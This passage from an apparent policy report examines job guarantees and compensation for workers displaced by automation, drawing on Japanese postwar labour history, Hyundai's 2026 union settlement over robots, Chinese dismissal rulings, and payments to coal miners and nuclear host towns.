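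Kato describes how the union and management at firm A, a large manufacturer, prepared for their main meetings. A month beforehand, a full-time union official went round the shop floors asking what members wanted to know. On one round, the official discovered that management's decision to cut the number of products was being carried out only on paper. The union sent management its questions seven to ten days before the meeting, where it heard the answers and asked follow-ups. Each side then circulated its own minutes, leaving out confidential matters.

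Workers who were consulted usually could not refuse. In 1988, 26 per cent of unionised workplaces whose committees discussed layoffs asked for employees' consent beforehand. Among those whose committees discussed restructuring, only 6 per cent did. At firm A, consultation through the committee had become something like joint decision-making by the mid-1980s, and the union tried to veto a new overseas plant. After the union's leader resigned in 1985, the company returned to a weaker form of consultation.

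Companies also showed that their job guarantees were serious by moving surplus workers to another line, another plant or a supplier instead of dismissing them. Courts reinforced this practice from the 1970s by striking down economic dismissals unless the employer had a real need to cut staff, had tried alternatives such as transfers, had chosen people fairly and had consulted them or their union.

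In return, workers gave up much of their right to refuse a transfer. The firm Toa Paint dismissed a salesman who turned down a move to Nagoya that would have separated him from his family, and in 1986 Japan's Supreme Court sided with the company. So a Japanese worker could be fairly sure of keeping a job but had little say over what the job was or where.

Some evidence suggests the bargain also benefited employers. Kato and Motohiro Morishima found that firms became 8 to 9 per cent more productive when they combined consultation at the top, participation on the shop floor, and a financial stake for employees. Firms that adopted only one or two of these saw no measurable gain, and the full gain took seven years. The firms chose to adopt the package, so some of the gain may reflect good management in general. A company that wants results from AI within a year has little reason to wait for cooperation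 to raise productivity.

Labour disputes in Japan continued under the bargain, rising from 3,051 in 1965 to 4,551 in 1970, and Ebisuno describes labour relations in those years as cooperation built on conflict. Every spring, workers refused particular terms and went back to work with the machines once they had a deal, which is better evidence of consent than the later calm.

### Factory robots in the 1980s

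Robots put more strain on the job guarantees than earlier machines had, because a welding robot did the same work as a welder. Japan installed more robots than any other country in the 1980s, and its unions put up very little resistance. Visiting journalists reported that workers named the robots after pop singers, and many attributed the workers' acceptance of robots to Japanese culture.

Job security explains workers' acceptance of new machinery at least as well. In March 1983 Nissan signed an agreement with its union on new technology. The company promised to consult the union before introducing it, not to dismiss or lay off members because of it, not to demote them or cut their pay, and to retrain those whose work changed. These terms were much more definite than the principles of 1955, so a member could have pointed to a breach.

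The robots also arrived under favorable conditions. The first ones mostly took over spot welding and spray painting, unpleasant and dangerous jobs that companies had trouble filling. Car output had grown enormously and exports were strong, so displaced workers could usually move to another job on the line. Nobody knows how Nissan's welders would have reacted to the same robots in a shrinking company. The 1980s show that a job guarantee and growth together were enough for workers to accept the robots, but not whether either would have been enough alone.

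### People outside the bargain

Long-term employment probably never covered more than about a third of Japan's workers. It mainly covered men with permanent posts in large companies.

Companies hired temporary and seasonal workers partly because they could let them go. In the early 1970s the journalist Satoshi Kamata worked at a Toyota plant on a six-month contract and wrote about the exhausting pace of the line and the injuries around him. After the oil shock of 1973, big manufacturers kept their regular staff by cutting overtime, freezing recruitment and ending contracts like his.

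Employers expected women to leave their jobs. Sumitomo Cement made female clerks promise to resign when they married or turned 30, until a Tokyo court ruled against it in 1966. Nissan made women retire five years earlier than men until 1981, when the Supreme Court ended the practice. Two years later, the company promised its union that no member would lose a job because of robots.

Subcontractors took much of the remaining risk. In the late 1950s, workers in small factories earned roughly half as much as those in the largest ones. Small firms could lose orders at short notice, and most of their workers had no union. A large company could therefore honour its job guarantee during a slump by cutting orders to its suppliers.

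### After 1990

The institutions survived after growth stopped, but much of what they had protected was lost. Kato found that just under 60 per cent of workplaces had a consultation committee in 1995, about the same as in 1988, but the committees met nine times a year instead of fourteen. Among workplaces that discussed layoffs in these committees, the share asking for prior consent rose from 26 to 35 per cent where there was a union and fell from 23 to 12 per cent where there was not.

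Firm A kept its committees and, as far as Kato could tell, the quality of the information it shared in them, but its workforce fell from about 57,000 to about 40,000 during the 1990s. In 1999 Nissan announced that it would cut 21,000 jobs worldwide and close three assembly plants in Japan. It relied more on retirements and transfers than on outright dismissals, but many families at its Murayama plant near Tokyo had to choose between moving to a distant plant and resigning. Nissan was close to bankruptcy for reasons unrelated to robots. The 1983 guarantee had protected union members from losing their jobs to new technology, but not from falling sales.

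Core workers did better than these cases suggest. Kato and Ryo Kambayashi later found that employees in their thirties and early forties with several years' service were about as likely to keep their jobs as before the slump. Employers adjusted by hiring fewer permanent staff. By 2013 nearly 37 per cent of employees were in part-time, temporary or agency work. When exports collapsed in late 2008, manufacturers ended the contracts of agency workers, some of whom lived in company dormitories and lost their homes too. About 500 people spent that New Year at a tent relief camp in central Tokyo.

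### Hyundai's settlement of 2026

Hyundai's union provoked President Lee's remark about the cart when it said at the start of 2026 that no humanoid robot would enter a plant without its agreement. By summer the demand was milder. 설 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령*, describes it as compulsory *consultation* before the company brings in AI or robots, with a guarantee of employment and working conditions. Members were in a strong bargaining position, since more than 86 per cent of them had voted in June to authorise a strike.

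The company was in a weaker position than Japanese carmakers had been in the 1960s. Its first-quarter sales had grown by 3.4 per cent, and operating profit had fallen by nearly a third because of American tariffs, as Lee Min-hyung reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). By the reasoning in the example of the imaginary plant above, a promise to keep everyone would soon have cost the company money.

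Strikes began on 13 July at two hours per shift and lengthened to four. On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By then each member had struck for 60 hours, which stopped the lines for 120 hours because the plants run two shifts. The two sides reached a tentative deal early on 25 August, 111 days after their first meeting.

| | Japan's 1955 principles | What Hyundai's union wanted | The deal of August 2026 |
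|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Avoid losses as far as possible, mainly through transfers | Guaranteed employment and conditions when AI and robots arrive | 200 production hires in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| Say over new machines | Joint study and discussion in each company | An agreement first (January), compulsory prior consultation (August) | Information on new projects and a joint response to change |
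| Gains | Fair shares for managers, workers and consumers | 149,600 won more a month in base pay and 30 per cent of last year's net profit | 100,000 won (about $72) more a month, a bonus of 400 per cent of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares |

The deal also stated that physical AI and robotics are essential to the company's competitiveness and survival, according to a Hyundai release quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). By agreeing to this statement, the union in effect accepted the argument that the technology is necessary. The reported terms include neither the veto the union had demanded in January nor a promise that no one will lose a job to robots.

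Members voted on 31 August. Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, gives 19,183 votes for and 11,914 against, on a turnout of 78.63 per cent. Since the union has 39,638 members, slightly under half of them voted for the deal. (The Korea Times' agency report put the membership at 400,000, which is evidently a slip for 40,000.)

Estimates of lost sales also differ. Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) puts them at more than 1 trillion won, while industry sources put them at more than 2.3 trillion, with 55,200 vehicles not built. The lower figure was probably an early or partial count, because it implies an average price of about 18 million won a vehicle, which is too low for Hyundai. The higher figure implies a plausible 42 million.

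### Pay or robots?

The sequence of events mostly suggests that the strikes were not a revolt against the robots, although some reporters treated them as one. Yoo (2026) did so in the headline *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, and Lee Min-hyung called new technology one of the key issues that delayed a deal.

When the union declared on 12 June that talks had broken down, an official told reporters that the pay rise was the most critical item (Star News Korea, 2026). On 6 July, a week before the first strike, *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (이데일리, 2026) reported that the two sides were already close to a special accord on the introduction of AI. Two days later they agreed to a joint study of fixed monthly pay, another of the union's responses to automation. By 24 July they were stuck on the reinstatement of dismissed workers, the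 retirement age and bonuses, according to *현대차, 임금협상 접점 없이 또 파업···29~31일 4시간씩 진행* (권, 2026).

Most of the 60 hours were about money and the treatment of older and dismissed workers. An industry expert quoted by 설 thought Hyundai's union members had learned from a recent bonus settlement at Samsung that holding out works. If so, the chip boom raised expectations at a company that does not share in it.

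The 500 posts were meant partly to calm fears about automation. *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'* (양, 2026) found the two sides deadlocked in early July, with new hiring one of the points in dispute. The study of monthly pay addresses a less obvious threat, which is that robots can cut production workers' income without taking their jobs, because these workers earn a good deal from overtime and night shifts. The union wants those allowances folded into a fixed salary. Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (2026) quotes a professor who objects that the company would lose the flexibility it needs when demand rises and falls. Hyundai stresses that it has agreed only to study the idea.

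권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, report the view that the deal traded the speed of automation for job security. The terms show little evidence of either half of that trade. The timetable for Atlas in Georgia has not changed, and the 500 hires equal little more than 1 per cent of the union's membership. *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist outlet generally hostile to union leaders, contrasts the hires with nearly 10,000 jobs cut over the past decade. Hyundai will also have to redeploy many workers while it rebuilds its first Ulsan plant and another line, according to 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*.

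It is hard to say what the members consented to, because they voted on pay and technology in a single ballot. A member who voted yes for the 12.7 million won did not necessarily endorse Atlas. But members could refuse, and nearly 12,000 did so without punishment, which workers in most of the earlier cases could not do. asiae.co.kr's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement* reported a similar deal in 2023, when 58.8 per cent approved a pay agreement under which Hyundai would introduce hypercasting, which moulds large sections of a car's body in one piece. The promise of hires has dates and numbers, so by the end of 2028 anyone will be able to check whether the company kept it. At Hyundai's sister company Kia, by contrast, the two sides agreed only to strive for competitiveness that leads to stable jobs.

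### Guarantees by law: rulings in China

Chinese workers cannot form independent unions that bargain as Hyundai's does, so any job guarantee has to come from the law. The Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a worker, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Several employers have argued that adopting AI is such a change.

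Arbitrators and courts in China have rejected the claim that adopting AI is an outside event that justifies dismissal. In December 2025 the Beijing labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His company switched to automated collection, abolished his department and dismissed him. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was an ordinary business decision, unlike a forced relocation, so the company could not pass the risk on to him. They said it should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or reassign him.

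In the spring of 2026 a court in Hangzhou publicised a similar ruling. A quality inspector had checked the output of AI models until the models could do most of his work. The company offered him a lower position with about 40 per cent less pay, and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal unlawful and the offer unreasonable.

In effect, the rulings apply the earlier reply to President Lee's cart by requiring a company that chooses the terms of adoption to bear the cost.

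However, they protect workers less than the headlines implied. The usual remedy for unlawful dismissal is double severance, or two months' pay for each year of service, so an employer with enough to gain from AI can pay it and dismiss the worker anyway. Another article of the same law allows mass layoffs after "major technological innovation" if the company has first tried changing contracts, heard the views of the union or staff, and reported its plan to the authorities. Employers can also let fixed-term contracts lapse. And Chinese courts are not bound by one another's rulings as English or American courts are, though officials publish model cases for other courts to follow.

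The government publicises these rulings while also pressing companies to meet its AI Plus targets. The two policies are consistent if officials want fast adoption without angry dismissed workers. But officials decide how to interpret the guarantee and can do so more loosely if growth falters, and workers have no way to hold them to it.

### Insiders and young applicants

Economists' standard objection to all such guarantees is that a company that cannot dismiss people when it automates will save on labour by not hiring. The guarantees then win real consent from existing workers but harm young applicants, who have no vote in the union and may never learn that a job would have existed.

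There is strong evidence, including the German robot study described earlier, that protecting existing workers' jobs can reduce hiring of young people. In Japan, the economist Yuji Genda found that companies with more middle-aged employees cut graduate hiring more during the 1990s slump. People who left school or university in those years, known as the "employment ice age", had lower pay and less secure work long afterwards. A 2025 Bank of Korea study estimated that after South Korea raised the minimum retirement age to 60, youth employment fell by 0.4 to 1.5 jobs for each additional older worker firms kept on. This finding is a problem for Hyundai's union, which wants to raise the retirement age to 65.

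Hyundai has already tried a job guarantee that protected regular workers at the expense of subcontracted ones. After a 36-day strike in 1998, the company dismissed 277 workers, including 144 women from the canteens. Two years later it promised the union full employment for regular workers, and the union agreed that subcontracted workers could make up as much as 16.9 per cent of the plants' workforce. The subcontracted workers did similar jobs on the same lines for less pay and could be dismissed first. Many spent the following two decades suing Hyundai to be recognised as its employees.

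Defenders of guarantees have a partial reply. Losing a job at 50 usually does more lasting damage to earnings than finding a first job a year late, so it may be fair for a company to shrink through retirement. This argument is weaker for the ice-age graduates, since for many of them the delay became permanent. But Hyundai's young applicants would gain nothing if the company replaced their parents' generation with robots. And without some guarantee, workers who can strike will block the machines, which doesn't help job seekers either.

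A job guarantee can protect more than a company's current employees. A union can bargain for a minimum number of hires, the same terms for subcontracted workers, or shorter hours that spread the remaining work. Hyundai's 500 posts are a small example of guaranteed hiring. The August deal also touched on the basic labour rights of indirectly employed workers, according to Lee Yun-hwa's *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement* (2026). The union could ask for more on both in 2027, when the wider collective agreement comes up for negotiation. But it has already postponed its demand for larger regular bonuses to the same talks, and the members who would receive those bonuses will vote on the result.

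## Compensation for workers who lose their jobs

When a company can't afford to keep all its workers, it or the government can still compensate those it lays off. Japan's government paid laid-off coal miners through a special scheme that ran for about forty years. More than 200,000 miners lost their jobs between 1955 and 2002. South Korea is collecting very large taxes from its chipmakers in 2026, but it is still debating whom to pay and for what.

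### Money that losers could receive

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that economists could say Britain had gained from repealing the Corn Laws, its tariffs on grain, in 1846. Consumers had gained and landlords had lost, and many economists doubted that they could weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Kaldor's reason was that the winners could have repaid the landlords in full and still come out ahead. He thought that whether anyone *should* repay them was a political question on which economists had no special authority. John Hicks took up the idea, which became the Kaldor–Hicks test. Ministers in effect apply it when they set a whole country's gains against its losses.

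Industry analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Bill proposed to safeguard workers from AI-driven job losses* estimate that an Atlas robot costs about 14 million won a year to maintain, while a Hyundai worker costs about 130 million. If one robot replaces one worker, Hyundai gains 116 million won a year, ignoring the price of the robot. If the worker finds another job at 70 million, he loses 60 million a year. Hyundai could make up his whole loss and keep 56 million, so the robot passes a test that requires only that the company could compensate him, even if it pays him nothing.

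Amartya Sen later argued that the test is unnecessary if the losers are compensated, because nobody is then worse off. If they aren't, it is hard to see why they should be comforted that they could have been. Tibor Scitovsky had shown in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the test, because a change alters prices and the distribution of wealth. The test is still useful in an argument with a government, because a minister who says that the country as a whole will gain from robots has conceded that there is enough money to compensate the people who lose.

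The 60 million figure is also an outsider's guess. The worker may care about his seniority, his friends or staying in Ulsan, and the only way to learn what he would accept is to make him an offer he can turn down.

Payments to all citizens do not specifically compensate workers for losing their jobs, though there may be good reasons to make them. If the government gives every citizen 150,000 won, a call-centre agent who has lost her job to a chatbot receives the same as an engineer whose company sold the AI chips, and the gap between them is as wide as before.

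### The strike at Miike

Coal was one of the first industries the Japanese government rebuilt after the war. By the late 1950s imported oil was cheaper, and the government had begun buying inefficient mines to close them. Mitsui, which owned the Miike mine on the island of Kyushu, wanted fewer miners there. It asked for volunteers to leave, but too few came forward. In December 1959 it dismissed nearly 1,300 men by name, several hundred of them union activists.

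The union rejected the list. Mitsui locked its members out in January 1960, and the dispute lasted more than nine months. Unions across the country sent money and pickets. A group of women in Fukuoka also started the Black Feather campaign, which collected more than 140 million yen for miners, according to *Stories from the Coal Mouth*, Allen's (1991) ethnography of the nearby Chikuho coalfield. In March a second union formed with the company's encouragement, and its members went back to work. Later that month a gangster stabbed a picket named Kiyoshi Kubo to death. Government mediators eventually proposed terms that let the dismissals stand, and the strikers gave in. By 1964 three-quarters of Miike's workforce belonged to the new union.

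The miners' unions then turned from the companies to the government. Allen reports that 50,000 miners gathered in Tokyo in December 1961 to protest against the switch to oil. The next spring the cabinet set up an inquiry into the industry, and a much better scheme for displaced miners followed in 1963. Although the miners had lost the strike, fear of another one probably helped bring about the new scheme.

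Shimazaki (2015), in *Support for Workers Displaced in the Decline of the Japanese Coal Industry*, cites the Japanese scholar Takashi Suganuma, who adds two more motives. Officials felt responsible for coal workers because the state had steered the industry's recovery. They also saw the decline as the result of world energy markets, which neither companies nor unions could control. Japanese officials in the early 1960s therefore treated outside pressure as a reason to pay workers, whereas President Lee treats it as a reason for workers to stop objecting.

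### The black notebook

The first law came in October 1959, as the dispute at Miike was growing. It offered displaced miners retraining, help with moving and finding work elsewhere, and places on public works, but this was not enough. Allen describes a plan from that time that included transfers, training or relief work for about 53,000 of the 90,000 miners expected to lose their jobs. In Tagawa, a mining city in Chikuho, the daily allowance for an unemployed miner was 315 yen, a little under 40 per cent of the average mining wage.

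The 1963 amendment replaced much of this with a personal entitlement. A miner who lost his job received a document registering him as a displaced coal worker, and people called the scheme the "black notebook". The holder drew unemployment insurance, at first for 270 days, and then an allowance while he looked for work, for three years in all. He could also get training and public housing, and firms that hired him could get a subsidy. Mine owners had to help find vacancies. By comparison, unemployment insurance in South Korea today lasts nine months at most.

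From 1967 miners also had their own pension on top of the ordinary one. Mine owners paid for it at 70 yen per ton of coal, and miners could draw it earlier than workers in other industries could draw theirs. Shimazaki thinks this eased the problem of finding jobs for the oldest men.

But the notebook was mainly for miners whom a coal company employed directly. Many day labourers and subcontractors, who did some of the worst work for the worst pay, qualified for neither the notebook nor the pension. Japan's big manufacturers also excluded day labourers and subcontractors from their job guarantees.

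### Who found the jobs

The allowance gave a miner time to look for work. Finding him a job was harder, because the mines were far from the cities and his skills were of little use elsewhere. The state relied on other people to find him one.

The closure of the Joban mine in Fukushima prefecture in April 1971 put 4,702 people out of work, the most from any single closure in Japan. The company and the union had set up a joint office in February, before formally agreeing to close the mine, and asked every worker what he wanted to do next. By early May they had 11,250 job offers for the 4,171 people who were looking, though only about a quarter of the jobs were local. Within 16 months 91 per cent of those looking had found work, according to Shimazaki, whose older count gives 88 per cent. Nearly a thousand went to a smaller mine that the company opened as part of the closure, and 1,115 left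 the prefecture, mostly for the Tokyo area.

Much of the help was personal. A public agency paid counsellors, usually former miners recommended by the union, and wives often came to the interviews to ask about housing, schools and elderly parents. When a mine in Kyushu closed in 1976, counsellors and company staff arranged extra trains and moved about 100 households to Tokyo, Osaka and elsewhere within a week. One man who left Hokkaido for the Tokyo suburbs in 1992 remembered 21 years later the two counsellors who had come to see how he was getting on.

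The miners needed these go-betweens partly because they distrusted the official job centre. Its staff could stop a man's benefit if they doubted his willingness to work, so he was careful about what he told them.

Shimazaki concludes that formal support left the basic problems of the unemployed unsolved, and that the results depended on how strong the company and the local community were. Support usually stopped after about a year, when subsidies to the new employers ran out. Many miners then lost their new jobs, and nobody kept good track of them afterwards.

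The boom also helped miners find new jobs. At Joban there were almost three vacancies for every job seeker. More than half of the miners who found work in the 1960s moved away from the coal prefectures, most often to Aichi, the home of Toyota. When the last two mines closed in 2001 and 2002, jobs were so scarce that the government extended unemployment insurance.

### What became of Chikuho

Chikuho had many small mines with weak unions or none, and mining there began to collapse before the notebook was introduced. According to Allen, who lived there in the late 1980s, mining's share of local jobs fell from 34 per cent in 1955 to less than 1 per cent in 1970. In 1960, 45 per cent of the workforce in Tagawa and the nearby town of Kawasaki was unemployed or on welfare.

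The miners there were entitled to severance pay, and many had also paid into company pension schemes. But few workers at the small mines received more than a month's severance, and some owners had spent the pension contributions on other businesses. By the time the men found out, the mine had closed, the union had dissolved, and the company said it was bankrupt. One campaigner for the miners knew of only one successful lawsuit.

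Mine owners did better than miners. The government bought the owners' closed mines, subsidised the coal price and took over the debts of the larger firms. Total spending on coal came to about 4 trillion yen. *Raking Japan Over the Coals*, a Los Angeles Times article from 2000, judged that the policy protected loss-making companies more than miners' jobs, but it also credited Japan with closing its mines with far less strife than Western countries.

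Some of the money went to the coalfields themselves. From the early 1960s a public corporation built industrial estates there, and ministries paid for roads. Manufacturing's share of jobs in Chikuho rose from 7 to 21 per cent by 1970, but the workforce was much smaller by then, and an ex-miner told Allen that the new employers wanted women on part-time wages. Other coal towns tried hot springs, vineyards and an *Anne of Green Gables* theme park. Yubari in Hokkaido borrowed so heavily to become a tourist resort that the city went bankrupt in 2007. Its population has fallen from more than 100,000 in 1960 to fewer than 7,000 now.

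Allen and Shimazaki give very different accounts, but both are probably right. Shimazaki studied large mines whose unions kept records and followed the workers who moved. Allen interviewed people who had stayed in the district that fared worst, while those who had done well were more likely to have moved to Nagoya.

### Did it hold?

Miners could not refuse the closures without punishment. Mitsui dismissed activists, and members of the militant union had trouble finding work at other mines. Miners had more choice about their next job. A miner at Joban could turn down a job in Tokyo and wait for one nearby, though his benefit might depend on a clerk's opinion of his attitude.

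Miners went on cooperating after the closures. No later dispute matched the one at Miike, and union officers ran much of the job placement. But the miners had just seen the strongest union in the industry lose, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they agreed.

The government kept its promise to notebook holders for four decades. The promise had named recipients and a fixed term, so it would have been clear if the government had broken it. The government made no such promise to most day labourers, and many owners of small mines broke their own promises.

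Compensation for miners did not meet this report's standard because they had no safe way to refuse. It was still a better offer than most displaced workers in the region received before or since, and for miners employed directly by a large mine in a boom year, it came close to meeting the standard.

### South Korea's windfall

The South Korean government can afford generous compensation. It expects Samsung and SK hynix alone to pay about 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025 (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). On 2 December parliament approved the Future Response Fund. *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that the fund will probably start with 201.5 trillion won, well above what the government first proposed.

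Helping workers displaced by AI is not one of the fund's purposes, though they may gain from some of its spending. When President Lee announced the fund in July, he separately pledged a much stronger safety net for people whose jobs AI affects but did not name an amount, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue* (2026).

The ruling party has gone further towards paying everyone. Its chairman, Kim Min-seok, wants a national dividend, the "K-Bonus". The boom has not reached most households, whose real income fell by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports an estimate that the government could find about 7.8 trillion won, or roughly 150,000 won (about $114) a person. The estimate relies on a rule that lets ministers change the fund's spending by up to 20 per cent without asking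 parliament. The fiscal researcher Rhie Sang-min objects that the rule covers only existing programmes, so a dividend would need a supplementary budget. The opposition says future generations would have to pay for the plan and warns that it would raise inflation.

Even if the dividend goes ahead, it would be small compared with what others have earned from the boom. Some staff in Samsung's memory division may receive bonuses of up to 600 million won this year, 4,000 times the dividend.

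Lee's larger idea is the "basic society", by which its supporters usually mean a basic income, some capital for each person and guaranteed public services. His statements have sometimes been cautious and sometimes bold. On 8 June he warned that pressure to redistribute company profits could drive away foreign investors (Yi, 2026, *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*). Two days later, Korean newspapers reported an interview with *The Economist* in which he called a form of basic income "one of the very useful policy options".

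Parts of it exist. The government is paying a monthly basic income to residents of some depopulating areas, and Lee went to inspect the pilot in October (The Korea Herald, *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme*, 2026). The welfare ministry is studying a version for young people. Lee's chief policy aide also wants the state to treat access to AI as a basic right and to provide free services (Bahk, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*, 2026), though this might be little consolation to people who have lost their jobs, such as translators.

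Jong-sung You, who directs an inequality research lab at Yonsei University, complained in the newspaper *Hankyoreh* in September that the government was rushing to build data centres without a blueprint for the basic society. He argued that early industrialisation spread some of its gains through hiring but AI will not, so the plan for sharing the gains has to begin at the same time as the growth. This seems right, and it conflicts with the president's request that voters wait.

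Targeted help has made less progress. In February 2026 Choi Eun-seok and ten other lawmakers from the conservative opposition proposed amending the AI Basic Act so that the national AI plan would have to cover job security and moves to new work. They had considered making companies that cut jobs create new roles elsewhere, but dropped this as unsuited to a framework law. The bill would require the government to have a policy but would not entitle any worker to money. Choi called the spread of robots an unstoppable trend, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Eunseok*, and the president agrees. The KCTU, the more militant union federation, instead wants an agreement with workers before the machines arrive.

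Compensating only the workers who lose their jobs to AI is harder than compensating coal miners was. When a mine closed, everyone knew who had worked there. If a call centre lets contracts lapse over three years, there is no clear list of the workers AI replaced, and managers can blame the economy. This is a reasonable argument for paying everyone, or at least everyone who loses a job for any reason.

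### Taiwan's cash and Singapore's insurance

In November 2025 Taiwan's government began paying each eligible resident NT$10,000 (about $325), at a total cost of roughly NT$236 billion. The opposition parties, which control the legislature, had pushed for the payments over the cabinet's resistance as a way of returning surplus tax revenue, much of it due to the boom in chip exports. Recipients did not have to show a loss. The same special act also funded help for firms and workers hurt by American tariffs, which was closer to compensation, though for tariffs rather than AI.

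In Singapore the debate is about everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. The law does not generally require employers to pay severance, known locally as retrenchment benefits. Official guidelines suggest two weeks' to one month's pay for each year of service, and most larger firms pay something. Since April 2025 the state has also offered up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose a job through no fault of their own, if they earned S$5,000 a month or less and keep looking for work. For someone who earned S$5,000 a month, the maximum payment replaces a fifth of their pay over those six months.

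On 5 August 2026 the opposition Workers' Party asked parliament to consider minimum retrenchment benefits and unemployment insurance. CNA's *WP asks for 'updated growth model' that benefits workers* (2026) reports that a minister of state, Dinesh Vasu Dash, replied that the government's economic blueprint already made similar recommendations. If so, the two sides are closer than they appear. But a recommendation that employers pay is much weaker than a law, because workers cannot sue an employer for ignoring it.

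### Do offers of compensation change minds?

Few researchers have directly tested whether offering people financial compensation makes them more willing to accept automation. Most have studied whether the threat of automation makes people want compensation, and their findings are mixed.

Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh told American workers how likely automation was to replace their occupation. Workers who received this information became more supportive of taxes and government handouts and more likely to say they would join a union, but no more willing to retrain. In Spain, by contrast, Aina Gallego and colleagues found that workers who worried about technology were little more supportive of compensation than others, and wanted the government to slow the technology down.

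An American experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik had results similar to the Spanish one. They described a factory that was about to lay off its workers, varied the reason, and let people choose between no government action, payments to the workers and protection from imports. When the reason was new technology, support for import protection rose and support for payments did not, even though tariffs don't stop companies from replacing workers with machines. Support for payments rose only when the reason was bad management.

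These respondents were mostly choosing a policy for other people, and none of them was offered an actual sum. The studies suggest that governments can't assume compensation will win agreement, but they don't show how a worker would respond to an offer of three years' income.

### Money, work and status

A common objection to compensation is that people want a job and the standing that comes with it more than they want money. The miners' experience gives this considerable support. Five months after two Sumitomo mines closed in Hokkaido in 1971, nearly half of the miners who had found work were at another mine, in an industry that everyone knew was dying. One miner from Tagawa moved his family to Miike rather than waste his skills building roads on a work scheme. In the late 1980s Miike let him go at 53 with a lump sum worth two years' wages. "Who'd employ an old man who has no useful work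 skills?" he asked Allen.

Among displaced miners, the young tended to want training and a new job quickly, while the oldest could take the early pension. For a man of 60, the money replaced his wage. Employers thought a miner of 53 too old to hire, but he was too young to retire, and two years' pay did not solve that problem.

Chikuho is strong evidence that money matters despite this objection. The miners who got no notebook and no severance did not get better jobs. Money paid for months of job hunting and for moving, and people without it took whatever work was nearest. Kazuko Tatefuji, a forewoman at Mitsui's Tagawa mine, went to a tile factory for less than a third of her old pay because she wanted to send her son to high school.

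The way people receive money also seems to affect their status. To claim welfare in Chikuho in the 1980s, people had to show that no relative could support them, and usually had to give up their car. A local doctor described the recipients to Allen as "users, and lazy". By then Tatefuji's pension was 85,000 yen a month, about 20,000 below the official minimum, and welfare made up the rest. She told Allen that welfare was her right. Miners with a black notebook did not have to defend their payments in this way.

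## Payments to communities that host power plants, chip factories and data centres

Governments compensate communities as well as individuals. A reactor or a high-voltage line serves the whole country, but the people who live nearby get the noise, the risk and the fall in land prices. A national vote can't show whether they consent, because the people who benefit greatly outnumber them. South Korea's energy ministry has used the example of a 58-kilometre power line that passes 52 villages of about 39 households each. If all 2,000 or so households voted against it, the national result would barely change.

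Payments to host communities also serve a different purpose from miners' allowances. An allowance helped a miner look for work and often move away, whereas most people beside a planned reactor want to stay. They have consented to the project only if their community could have refused it.

### Japan's three laws of 1974

In 1974, the year after the oil shock, Kakuei Tanaka's government passed three laws to persuade towns to accept power stations. One taxed electricity, another put the proceeds in a special account, and the third paid them out to the areas around the plants. Consumers paid the tax through their bills. In the mid-2000s the rate was 400 yen per 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so a household using 300 kilowatt-hours a month paid 120 yen, which few people would have noticed.

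According to *Cost of Nuclear Power in Japan*, published by the anti-nuclear information centre CNIC, members of parliament heard during the debate that nuclear plants would bring far fewer jobs and less business than other industries. The grants were meant to make up for this shortfall.

The payments were large for small communities. *Nuclear Power and Fukushima Finances 3* (Fukushima Energy Coast, 2012) reports that one reactor brought its prefecture and the surrounding municipalities about 121.5 billion yen over 45 years. The city of Tsuruga, which hosted two nuclear sites, received 46.27 billion yen between 1974 and 2010, according to *State pours subsidies to NPP-hosting municipalities* (Japan Press Weekly, 2011). That is about 18,000 yen a year for each resident, excluding property tax. The weekly belongs to the Japanese Communist Party and disapproves of the grants. For many years,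 towns could spend the money only on building roads, halls, sports centres and the like, and had to cover the running costs themselves.

### Why host towns wanted more reactors

Towns received much of the money early, because grants were most generous during construction and property tax on a reactor falls as the equipment ages. Suppose a town levies a 1.4 per cent tax on a reactor that costs 400 billion yen and whose taxable value falls by 14 per cent a year. The town collects 5.6 billion yen at first, 2.6 billion after five years and 1.2 billion after ten. Small towns have to share some of this with the prefecture, but their income falls in much the same way. By then the town also has to pay to run facilities such as a sports centre, and the simplest way to restore its income is to host another reactor.

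In the 1990s, property tax on the second reactor at the Shimane plant in western Japan supplied up to three-quarters of its host town's tax revenue. Zentaro Aoyama, the mayor at the time, told The New York Times (2011) that the expected fall in this revenue was one reason the town sought a third reactor. He had no regrets, and thought the plant had kept the town from emptying as much of rural Japan had. The town could legally have refused a reactor, but it had few other offers of money, and it spent its first compensation payment, in the late 1960s, on indoor plumbing.

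Onitsuka, in *Hooked on Nuclear Power*, calls this pattern a vicious cycle. *The Deep Economic Relationship Between Japan's Nuclear Power Industry and Regional Communities* is more favourable, arguing that property tax revenue levelled out without disappearing, and that from the late 1990s towns with three or four reactors had enough money to support other industries. Both accounts may be right, since the towns that escaped dependence were those that had already accepted several reactors.

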